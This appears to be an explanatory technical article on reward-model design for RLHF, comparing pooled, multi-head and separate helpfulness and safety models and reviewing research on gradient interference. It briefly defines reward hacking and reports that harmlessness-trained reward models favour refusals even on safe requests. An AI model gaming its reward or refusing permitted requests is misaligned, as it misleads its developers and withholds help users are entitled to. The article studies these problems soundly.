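# One shared reward model with several heads, or a separate reward model for each attribute

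## Which reward-model designs are being compared?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to be a helpful and safe assistant. Annotators compare or rate responses to a set of prompts, and developers fit a reward model to those judgments. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers use the reward model's scores at this stage because the language model produces too many responses for annotators to read.

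A common algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write its objective in a form that amounts to maximising

average score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Human preferences enter this formula only through the score. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training produces more of that kind. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

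Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. In a language model, a stack of transformer layers turns text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a last layer uses that vector to predict the next token. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes replacing this last layer with one that outputs a single number. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same change, using one linear layer. The transformer layers are the reward model's backbone, and the small output layer is its head.

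But people want more than one thing from a response. Helpfulness, correctness and safety (which many papers call harmlessness) are separate attributes. When two attributes rank the responses to a prompt in opposite orders, the prompt is a conflicting case. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers in full and is better structured. The full answer ranks higher on helpfulness, and the refusal ranks higher on safety.

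### The two losses

Annotators can supply pairs or ratings, and each format has its own loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For pairs, developers use the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of other response)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a helpfulness model scores the full reply 1.2 and the refusal 0.2. The gap is 1, so the probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training also adjusts the swapped scores more strongly, because the size of the loss's slope is one minus the probability, which is 0.73 for the swapped scores and 0.27 for the original ones.

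The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31, and adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. A score therefore has no natural zero and is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. For this reason, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports score differences within each configuration and uses one shared reward model to compare across language models.

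For ratings, developers use the regression loss:

loss = (score − rating)²

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Safety is not one of them, but its squared error would be calculated the same way. If annotators rate the full reply 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the model predicts 3.2 and 0.5, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.25, which total 0.89. Regression ties the score to a fixed scale, so a 3 on one prompt is comparable with a 3 on another.

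Ratings and preference labels each lose information that the other keeps. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ArmoRM reward model, points out that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

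The same team then trained both kinds of model on matched data with the same 70-billion-parameter base. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0%, the plain Bradley-Terry loss reached 91.5%, and a Bradley-Terry variant that gives more weight to strong preferences reached 92.7%. If a study changes both the loss and the architecture, the loss could therefore account for about a percentage point of the difference in scores. Zhang and colleagues combine the two losses, training one head with Bradley-Terry and others with regression, all on one backbone. The two datasets need not contain the same prompts.

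### One score, several heads or several models

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and f(x, y) is the vector the backbone produces. A linear head multiplies each number in the vector by its own weight and adds up the results, which gives w · f(x, y) (leaving out a constant). The subscript k marks an attribute. The table gives the score in each design and the labels each design receives for the serial-killer prompt.

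| Design | Score | Labels for the conflicting case | Weights that both attributes train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled single-score model | w · f(x, y) | One output receives "full reply wins" from helpfulness data and "refusal wins" from safety data | Backbone and head |
| Multi-head model | w_k · f(x, y) | Helpfulness head: full reply wins. Safety head: refusal wins | Backbone |
| Separate models | w_k · f_k(x, y) | Helpfulness model: full reply wins. Safety model: refusal wins | None |
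| Frozen backbone with trained heads | w_k · f(x, y), with f fixed | As for the multi-head model | None |
| One adapter per attribute | w_k · f(x, y; W + ΔW_k), with W fixed | Helpfulness adapter and head: full reply wins. Safety adapter and head: refusal wins | None |

The differences are easier to see with a toy backbone whose vector has only two numbers. The first measures how fully a response does what the user asked, and the second measures how safe it is. The refusal gets (1, 3) and the full reply gets (4, 0). Real vectors have thousands of entries, few of which have such a clear meaning.

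In a pooled single-score model, one head has to fit both labels. With weights (1, 0), it scores the full reply 4 and the refusal 1, which satisfies the helpfulness label but badly violates the safety label, for a combined Bradley-Terry loss of 3.10. With weights (1, 1), both responses score 4 and the combined loss is 1.39. No other weights give a lower loss, because a tie is the best fit to two opposite labels on one pair. If three labels in four favour the refusal, the best fit scores the refusal higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The mix of labels in the data therefore weights the two attributes, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose.

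Datasets seldom contain the same pair twice with opposite labels, so the contradiction is usually less direct than this. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) describe the usual form of naive mixing, in which one dataset labels the more helpful response as the winner and the other labels the safer response as the winner. A pooled model can then learn to guess from the prompt which standard applies, but with only one output it can't record that the full reply was both more helpful and more dangerous.

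A multi-head model has that second output. If the helpfulness head has weights (1, 0) and the safety head has weights (0, 1), the two heads produce both correct orderings from the same two vectors, each by a margin of 3, for a combined loss of 0.10. *HelpSteer2* uses this design, with one linear layer that returns five scores. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a method for models that handle images as well as text, attaches a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head to one trained backbone. Both sets of labels still adjust that backbone, so they can still require conflicting changes to the vector, even though they no longer share an output.

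With a separate reward model for each attribute, a safety label never changes the helpfulness model's weights. *Llama 2* and *Safe RLHF* are the best-known examples of this design. Developers often start both models from the same pretrained network and then fine-tune them separately, so the two can have much in common without sharing any weights that fine-tuning changes.

Any design with more than one score needs a combination rule, a formula that turns the scores into the single reward that PPO maximises. A pooled model doesn't need one because the mixture of its training data already determines how the attributes combine into one score.

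### Frozen backbones and adapters

Two intermediate designs keep a common backbone but stop the attributes from training it jointly.

The simpler option is to freeze the backbone and train only the heads. ArmoRM, from Wang and colleagues, does this with linear heads for 19 objectives. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores the quality of research questions, uses larger heads, with a small transformer for each objective on top of a frozen language model.

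When the backbone is frozen and each head has its own weights, the terms of the total loss share no trainable weights, so fitting the heads together gives the same result as fitting them one at a time. Safety labels can neither damage nor improve the helpfulness head. Each head can use only the information already in the backbone's output vector. If the toy backbone had never learned its second number, the refusal's vector would be (1) and the full reply's would be (4). A linear safety head could still rank the refusal first by giving the remaining number a negative weight, but it would then treat every helpful response as dangerous.

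An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train for one attribute while the large common network stays as it is. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, gives each attribute its own adapter and its own head. In his notation, the vector for attribute i is

z_i = (W_base + ΔW_i) x

and the score is σ(w_i z_i + b_i), where x now stands for the whole input and b_i is a constant. W_base is the common network and ΔW_i is the adapter. His attributes are finer than helpfulness and safety. For role-play prompts he trains six, among them empathy and conversational sense.

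Adapters can change the vector separately for each attribute, which a frozen backbone does not allow. Like separate models, they also keep each attribute's training independent. But the attributes share a starting point, which in Quan's system is a reward model he first trained on overall preferences for the task. An adapter design can therefore inherit a compromise already built into the base model.

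### Separate labels are not separate networks

In this literature, "decoupled" can describe the labels, when annotators judge each attribute separately, or the networks, when developers train a separate model for each attribute. Many projects do both, which makes it easy to credit one with the effect of the other.

Decoupled labels, which rate each attribute separately, have benefits that don't depend on a reward model. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and safety independently, and in a comparison run had them give one overall preference. Agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% for the overall preference. In a small study of creative text by Quan, annotators also agreed more on single qualities such as readability than on which response was better overall. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*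 (2026) describes the decoupling in *Safe RLHF* as happening during annotation, where the same questions and answers yield two parallel datasets. They could be used to train two models, two heads on one backbone, or a single pooled score. *HelpSteer2* uses decoupled labels with a shared network.

How often the labels conflict depends on the annotators' instructions. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) tell annotators to treat safety as independent of accuracy, informativeness and instruction-following. Their guidelines note that a fully accurate answer about making a bomb would be perfect on those three and would become less safe as it improved on them. But a harmful request does not always produce conflicting labels. In one of their published examples, about bribing an official without leaving evidence, the response that warned against the bribe and suggested a lawyer was labelled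 both more helpful and safer. Labels can also conflict when neither response refuses. In another example, both responses explained how to break into a government database, but one was labelled more helpful and the other safer.

Results from the same dataset show how hard it is to separate the effects of the two decisions. Ji and colleagues collected both decoupled labels and a single overall preference, then fine-tuned three Alpaca language models with each. Ordinary RLHF used the overall preferences, and the Safe RLHF method used the decoupled labels. On the second of the three models, the harmlessness win rate over the untuned version was 88.6% with overall preferences and 94.0% with decoupled labels. On the first, the rates were nearly the same, at 86.1% and 86.5%. Helpfulness rose on all three. But the Safe RLHF runs also added a second network and a different optimisation method that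 adjusts the weight on safety during training, so the labels, the extra network or the optimiser could each account for the gain.

A related problem affects much of the evidence on interference, the loss of accuracy on one attribute caused by training the same weights on another. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness portions. They trained some models on one portion and others on both, and every model had a single scalar head. The study therefore compares pooled single-score models with separate models and does not test multi-head models.

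The gap matters because going from a pooled model to separate models changes both the number of outputs and the number of backbones. A pooled model may do worse because one number cannot express two orderings, which a second head would fix. It may instead do worse because the two attributes need different vectors from the backbone, in which case a second head would help little. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing a multi-head model with a pair of separate models that use the same base network, labels and loss.

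## How can two objectives interfere in shared weights, and how can they help each other?

Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks, studied interference well before anyone built reward models for chat assistants. Most of their experiments use images or translation, so their numerical results apply to reward models only by analogy, but the mechanisms apply more directly. These mechanisms explain both interference and its opposite, positive transfer, in which training shared weights on one attribute improves accuracy on another.

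### Conflict in the head

Suppose r, one number in the backbone's vector, is 1 when a response is a refusal and 0 otherwise. A helpfulness head can give r a weight of −1 and a harmlessness head can give it +1. The heads then rank a refusal and a full reply in opposite orders while using the same feature.

The training signals that reach the backbone also agree. When the two labels conflict, the helpfulness label ranks the full reply higher. The helpfulness head gives r a weight of −1, so training raises r on the refusal to lower its helpfulness score. The safety label ranks the refusal higher, and the safety head gives r a weight of +1, so training again raises r on the refusal. Both labels make r a sharper refusal detector. A pooled single-score model has only one weight for r, so one label raises r on the refusal and the other lowers it. A missing head therefore causes conflict in the backbone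 too, and adding the head removes that conflict.

A single score has to capture when refusing is right. Let q be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose the head can use only these two features:

score = a·r + b·q

Both responses answer the same prompt, so b·q cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss compares them. The refusal leads by a on every prompt, harmful or not. The backbone has to supply a third feature, the product of the first two:

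score = a·r + b·q + c·r·q

The refusal's score now exceeds the other response's by a + c·q. With a = −1 and c = 2, the refusal scores 1 lower on harmless prompts and 1 higher on harmful ones. A linear head cannot multiply two features, so the backbone has to learn the product. Transformers can do this, but only if the training data includes enough prompts of both kinds to make the product worth learning.

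Tanwar and Atanasova tested their harmlessness-only models on XSTest, which mixes requests that deserve a refusal with safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. The models ranked the better response higher on 98.67% of pairs where refusing was right, but on only 5.76% of pairs where answering was right. Guessing would give 50% on both. The models had apparently learned to score refusals higher almost regardless of the prompt. Multiplying their scores by −1 would raise accuracy on the safe requests to about 94%, so a helpfulness head could use the same feature with the opposite sign.

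However, adding a second head does not determine when to refuse. If the final reward is a fixed weighted sum of the two toy heads, with weights α and β, it equals (β − α)·r, which has the same sign on every prompt. More generally, a weighted sum of linear heads on one backbone is itself a linear head on that backbone. The dependence on the prompt must come from either a safety head that can use r·q or a combination rule that changes with the prompt.

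### Conflict in the backbone

Even with two heads, both losses change the same backbone weights. For each loss, training computes a gradient, which lists how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, or equivalently, when their dot product is negative.

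Take a backbone with only two shared weights. Let g_h and g_s be the directions that reduce the helpfulness and safety losses fastest:

g_h = (3, 1) and g_s = (−2, 1)

If the update direction for helpfulness is (3, 1) and the one for safety is (−2, 1), their dot product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so they conflict. The cosine is −0.71, an angle of 135 degrees. Ordinary training adds the two directions and steps along (1, 2). For a small step, the progress on an attribute is roughly the dot product of the step with that attribute's direction. Progress on helpfulness is therefore 3 + 2 = 5, while progress on safety is −2 + 2 = 0, even though the safety loss was half of the objective.

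Yu and colleagues proposed a method called PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each one the part that points against the other:

g_h − (g_h · g_s / |g_s|²) g_s = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

g_s − (g_s · g_h / |g_h|²) g_h = (−2, 1) + (1.5, 0.5) = (−0.5, 1.5)

The sum is (0.5, 3.5), which gives progress of 5 on helpfulness and 2.5 on safety. PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict.

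The PCGrad step is also longer, which may explain some of the apparent gain for safety. The last two columns below rescale every step to length 1.

| Step | Direction | Helpfulness progress | Safety progress | Helpfulness, length 1 | Safety, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | (3, 1) | 10 | −5 | 3.16 | −1.58 |
| Safety only | (−2, 1) | −5 | 5 | −2.24 | 2.24 |
| Plain sum | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 2.24 | 0 |
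| PCGrad | (0.5, 3.5) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

For updates of equal length, PCGrad gives up some progress on helpfulness to gain some on safety. A developer could get the same direction by weighting the losses, because (0.5, 3.5) equals 1.5 g_h + 2 g_s. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad is in general equivalent to rescaling the task losses by amounts that change from step to step.

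Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own, since the average gradient is still the right direction for reducing the average loss. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other, so that it dominates the sum, and the loss surface curves sharply. Under sharp curvature the slope changes within a single step, so the dominant task improves less than expected from its gradient and the other task deteriorates more. They call the combination of these three conditions the "tragic triad". Their guarantee that one PCGrad step reaches a lower loss than one summed step depends on all three and on a large enough step. The guarantee doesn't cover the toy example, because its two gradients are so similar in length that their cosine would have to be −0.94 or lower.

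Conflict can also be expected late in any successful run, because the gradients add up to zero at the minimum of a summed loss. Unless both attributes have reached their own minimum, the two gradients there are equal in length and exactly opposite. A negative cosine near the end of training may therefore just mean that the model has reached a compromise. Yu and colleagues proved that for two convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), PCGrad either reaches the lowest value of the summed loss or stops at another point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. With more than two tasks, PCGrad works well only if it projects the gradients in random order, which *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) takes as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always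 be correct.

Gradient conflict is therefore weaker evidence than interference, which is a measured loss of accuracy. Tanwar and Atanasova also found neurons that both objectives use in incompatible ways. However, they found them in models with a single head, so the cause could be that both objectives had to share one output.

### Capacity, dataset size and loss scale

A network with too few weights cannot hold every feature its tasks need. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) measured interference between languages by comparing the test loss of a model trained on one language pair with that of a same-sized model trained on several. One pair had 15 million examples, a fifth of all the data. Models with 11 million and 44 million parameters showed severe interference on that pair. At 176 million, the interference disappeared,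 and at about 700 million, the other languages helped.

More recently, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Adding languages raised the loss on each one, but again by less in larger models. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a well-organised representation space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In reinforcement learning, *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) found that networks that predict future reward stopped improving at around 64 million parameters when trained on one task, but kept improving beyond 250 million when trained on many.

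Reward models usually have more parameters than those translation models and far fewer labels, so limited capacity alone should seldom cause much interference. It is a more plausible cause in Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments, which used the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. But limited capacity may not be the only cause. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020) found interference even with small training corpora and attributes it to a more basic conflict between the languages. The studies also disagree about how much similarity between languages matters. Shaham and colleagues found that the choice of the other language hardly mattered once the main pair had plenty of data, whereas Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a script or a language family clearly improved transfer. It is hard to say which result applies to helpfulness and safety, because there is no agreed measure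 of how similar two attributes are.

Dataset size matters separately from capacity. If a developer has 90,000 helpfulness pairs and 10,000 safety pairs and samples them evenly, nine updates in ten come from helpfulness. A common remedy is a sampling temperature T, which sets each dataset's share in proportion to

(its fraction of the data)^(1/T)

Safety keeps its 10% share with T = 1, and gets 25% with T = 2 and about 39% with T = 5. Shaham and colleagues found that T = 5, the usual choice in translation, caused avoidable interference in their larger models, and that 1 or 2 often worked better both for languages with a lot of training data and for those with little. They suspect that poor tuning of T explains some earlier reports of severe interference.

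Loss scale can have the same effect as dataset size. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap never exceeds 1, while the slope of the regression loss is twice the error, so it can reach 8 on a scale from 0 to 4. When a backbone receives both losses, as in the design from Zhang and colleagues, the regression heads can dominate its updates unless the developer rescales them. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) trained one small network to classify one handwritten digit and redraw another, tasks whose gradients differ in size. With equal loss weights, classification was 1.0% worse than in a network trained for it alone, and redrawing was 16.9% worse. With a method that rebalances the gradients, classification was 1.7% worse and redrawing 2.6% worse. Unequal scales are not always harmful, though. Kurin and colleagues trained on street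 scenes where one loss was about ten times the other, and simply adding the losses worked as well as any method designed to correct the imbalance.

### How one attribute's labels can help another

The usual argument for sharing weights is that it improves data efficiency and reduces overfitting, which *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Crawshaw (2020), lists among the advantages of multi-task learning. Helpfulness and safety both depend on features such as what the user is asking for, whether the response answers it, and whether the response refuses, so labels for either attribute can teach the backbone these features.

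A simplified calculation shows when this pays. Suppose each attribute needs an estimate of one quantity and has n labels, each with noise of variance σ². Estimating it separately gives an expected squared error of σ²/n. Averaging both sets of labels halves this, but if the true values differ by δ, the shared estimate is off by δ/2:

shared error = σ²/(2n) + δ²/4

Sharing is better if δ² is less than 2σ²/n. With σ = 1, the true values can differ by up to 0.14 when each attribute has 100 labels, but only by 0.014 when each has 10,000. In this calculation, sharing helps most when labels are scarce or noisy, and less as data accumulates. The calculation overstates the harm from sharing because it assumes both attributes use a single estimate, which is only partly true of a multi-head model.

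The gain is not guaranteed, even for related attributes. Zhang and colleagues prove that their heads can improve one another, but they assume that the overall preference correlates positively with the attribute scores. This assumption may not hold for helpfulness and safety.

Tanwar and Atanasova's results appear to show positive transfer. On one adversarial test, which pairs a response that follows the instruction with one that only looks good, the helpfulness-only models chose correctly in 23.47% of pairs and the harmlessness-only models in 74.25%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses. A simpler possible explanation is that the harmlessness-only models prefer roughly the opposite of what the helpfulness-only models prefer, which helps when the attractive response is the wrong one. Reversing the helpfulness-only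 scores would give about 76.5% on this test, very close to the harmlessness-only result. On an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, reversing them would give 12.6%, and the harmlessness-only models scored 17.83%. The pooled models scored about as badly as the helpfulness-only ones on the adversarial test, so joint training on one score did not preserve the advantage.

### Which tasks belong in one network

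Before 2022, several vision studies tried to predict which tasks would help each other. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) used about 4 million images of buildings to train networks on every combination of five tasks, such as estimating depth and detecting edges. For each pair of tasks, they compared one network trained on both with two half-sized networks trained on one task each.

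Pairing tasks made performance 1.15% worse on average in a small network of about 4 million parameters. In a network of 16.5 million, it improved performance by 13.54%, though two of the five tasks accounted for almost all of the gain. Different pairs worked well in the two networks. Similar tasks did not reliably help each other. For example, depth and surface orientation both describe 3D shape, but they did slightly worse together in the small network.

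Their experiment with less data goes against the statistical argument, which implies that sharing should be more valuable when data is scarce. When they cut the training set to 200,000 images, the average gain from pairing fell from 13.54% to 2.6%, and most tasks got worse. One experiment in vision does not refute the argument, but it means a developer with few safety labels can't assume that adding helpfulness data will make up for the shortage.

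One task could also help another without benefiting itself. Adding surface orientation improved the other task in 15 of 16 networks, but performance on surface orientation usually got worse. For this reason, the best solution with an unlimited budget used five networks, three of which were each trained on three tasks but used for only one. A developer could do the same with reward models by training a helpfulness model with an extra safety head, discarding that head, and training a separate safety model.

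Whether sharing appears to help or hurt depends on what the comparison holds fixed. In the small-network experiments, one network for all five tasks had a 19.00% worse total loss than five separate networks of the same size. Its total loss was 0.34% better than that of five networks that each used a fifth of the computation. Likewise, two separate reward models, each the same size as a multi-head model, have twice its parameters in total, so that comparison does not hold the budget equal.

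Testing every combination of tasks takes a lot of compute. In *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) trained all tasks together once and measured how an update from one task's gradient changed another task's loss. Groups chosen this way had 10.0% lower test loss than a single network trained on all the tasks, and the search was 11.6 times faster than a leading alternative. The same measurement would be easy to make on a reward model, by taking a step on a batch of safety labels and checking whether the helpfulness loss rises or falls. It fits the definition of interference better than the cosine between gradients does, because it measures the change in loss directly.

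### Weighted sums and special gradient methods

PCGrad is one of many methods that change how a network combines gradients from different tasks. Yu and colleagues reported large gains with it, including more than 30 percentage points on a set of robot-control tasks. Two 2022 studies then tuned more carefully and compared such methods with a plain or weighted sum of the losses.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained translation models from English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French data from 10% to 90% and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other, which traced a curve of the best available trade-offs. Every specialized optimization method they tried, including PCGrad, landed on that curve, and none did better. Computing a gradient for each task also slowed training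 from about 12 steps per second to about 5. When they used the extra computation for a deeper model instead, both languages improved along the whole curve.

They also found that the choice of learning rates was a likely source of the earlier gains. Trying a different set of three learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A new method can therefore seem better because its baseline had a poor learning rate, and repeating the runs with new seeds would not reveal this.

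Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the simplest baseline, a sum with equal weights. Once they added standard measures against overfitting, no special method consistently beat this sum on images or robot control. On a dataset with 40 labels for each face, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum per pass through the data. They suggest that the special methods help mainly by limiting overfitting, which other techniques can do with less compute.

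Minimizing a weighted sum of losses can miss a balanced model, whatever the weights. Suppose three models have losses on two tasks of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Neither of the first two beats the third on both tasks. But if the weights add up to 1, the third model's weighted loss is always 0.6, and one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the third. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen in linear multi-task networks and that balanced trade-offs are especially likely to be missed. This would matter to a developer who wants a reward model that is fairly good at both attributes.

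Gama and Grassi's 2025 experiments partly reconcile these findings. The table shows average performance relative to a separate network for each task, so zero means that the shared network did as well on average as the separate ones.

| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, redraw another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Three tasks on street scenes | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
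| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did badly on these harder problems, but fixed weights that Gama and Grassi took from runs of the special methods nearly matched the best method. The gap between equal weights and special methods was larger where the gradients agreed less. Finding good weights from scratch takes many training runs, and *AutoScale* (2025) describes this as the main open problem for weighted sums. The search is short with only two attributes, because a developer needs to vary only one ratio. The practical case for a special method is therefore weaker for helpfulness and safety than for 11 properties of molecules.

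In the molecule problem, the shared network did more than 50% worse than separate networks even with the best balancing method, so better balancing does not always make sharing worthwhile.

### Evidence from language models and reward models since 2025

None of those comparisons used a reward model, and Gama and Grassi tested no language tasks. Recent work on language models finds persistent gradient conflict in some settings and very little in others. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains one model both to find relevant database columns and to write queries. The gradients for the two tasks conflicted in a large share of updates throughout training, and the paper explains that it uses PCGrad because simply adding the gradients can damage both abilities. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a consistently negative cosine between the gradients of a user's task and a safety objective when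 a quarter of the user's data was harmful. That mixture makes conflict almost certain, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary preference data.

In other cases there is little conflict to remove. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) shows that projection barely changes the step when two gradients are almost perpendicular, and it brought only marginal gains in the paper's experiments. *ORPG* (2026) found that usefulness and harmlessness gradients were mostly aligned while a language model was trained on both rewards. Conflict can also differ between parts of the same network. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies projection to each module separately, so that a conflict in one module does not alter updates in the rest. This method scored slightly better than projection over the whole model.

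Whether objectives are trained together or one after another may matter more than how their gradients are combined. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and coding. Training on fixed example answers one subject after another lowered average accuracy by a relative 23.1% from the starting model's, while mixing the four subjects raised it by 7.4%. Training on science alone cut logic accuracy from 31% to 10%. Reinforcement learning caused much less damage, and its weight changes for different subjects were almost perpendicular. Reward-model training fits fixed labels, so the results for fixed answers are the closer comparison. They suggest that training a reward model on helpfulness and then fine-tuning its backbone on safety labels is riskier than training on both together.

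*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence in favour of special methods. It trains a language model on separate preference losses, including helpfulness and harmlessness, with no reward model. Its conflict-aware method gave better trade-offs than earlier reward-free methods on several families of language models. This is a counterexample to the pattern from 2022, but how strong it is depends on how well the older methods were tuned.

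Studies of reward models themselves mostly report positive transfer, but between tasks that have little reason to conflict. *Visual-ERM* (2026) checks how faithfully generated code reproduces an image such as a chart or table. Training on all three of its data types gave more consistent results across them than training on one, with no obvious interference. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) found that learning to judge both the understanding and the generation of images and video helped more than the extra data alone would explain. In both papers, the tasks differ in what the model judges, and doing well on one does not make a response worse on another.

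*MENLO* (2025) comes closer, because it scores four qualities of the same kind of response. It compared a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on all four with judges trained on one each. Joint training was about as good on three of the qualities, and better on one of those, tone. It did not help with factual accuracy about a particular region, where the judge was already weak, and sometimes made it worse. However, the four qualities rarely require opposite rankings, and the judge has no separate heads. None of these studies measured the gradients that a helpfulness head and a safety head send into one reward-model backbone.

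## Why have developers trained separate helpfulness and safety models?

Two projects from 2023, Meta's *Llama 2* chat models and the Safe RLHF method that Dai and colleagues developed at Peking University, made separate helpfulness and safety models a familiar design. The language models they used are now several generations old, but developers still use similar designs.

Meta's *Llama 2* argues that a single reward model could struggle to do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, citing earlier work, chiefly Anthropic's 2022 finding that the two can act as opposed objectives. Dai and colleagues were more concerned with labeling, where annotators find it confusing to weigh helpfulness against harm in one judgment, and with language-model training, where two scores let a developer adjust the balance. These reasons justify two sets of labels and two outputs, but a single backbone with two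 heads could also have both.

### Two models trained on mixed data

Meta argued that a single reward model has to both distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones and judge responses (the product r·q does this in the earlier toy example). It expected the task to be easier for two separate models.

Meta's annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated how much better the chosen one was on a four-point scale, up to "significantly better". For the safety portion, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, chose the safer response and recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of these pairs only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one.

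Meta started both reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they scored. It worried that a mismatch could lead a reward model to favour false statements.

The two models had separate weights and each gave a single score, but both were trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. Half of the helpfulness model's data was Meta's helpfulness data, and the rest came from Meta's safety data and public datasets. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Meta found that this 10% was especially useful on pairs where both responses were safe, and it saw no negative transfer from the public datasets.

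The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model scored the annotators' choice higher.

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta safety, "significantly better" pairs | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Meta helpfulness, "significantly better" pairs | 64.6 | 80.7 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7 | 71.0 |
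| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4 | 72.0 |

Each model did best on its own attribute, but this does not show that separate models were better than a joint one. Different training mixtures alone could produce that pattern, and *Llama 2* reports no accuracy for a joint model. One backbone with two heads, or even one score trained on all the data, might also have reached 64.5% on safety and 63.2% on helpfulness.

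The helpfulness model is the closest to a joint model in these results, since it trained on a large share of other data. It scored 1.7 points lower than the safety model on Meta's safety test. Almost half of that gap came from an extra loss term that Meta added to the safety model, which scored 63.7% without it. The safety model's advantage was larger on pairs where annotators had a strong preference. It got 5.7% of those pairs wrong, compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model, and Meta considered accuracy on them the most important for improving the chat model.

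These averages also show little about cases where helpfulness and safety conflict. In 82% of the safety comparisons, the two responses had the same safety label. The final safety model ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly when only the chosen response was safe, but 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Meta did not break the results down by whether the more helpful response was also the less safe one.

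### A safety score with a fixed zero

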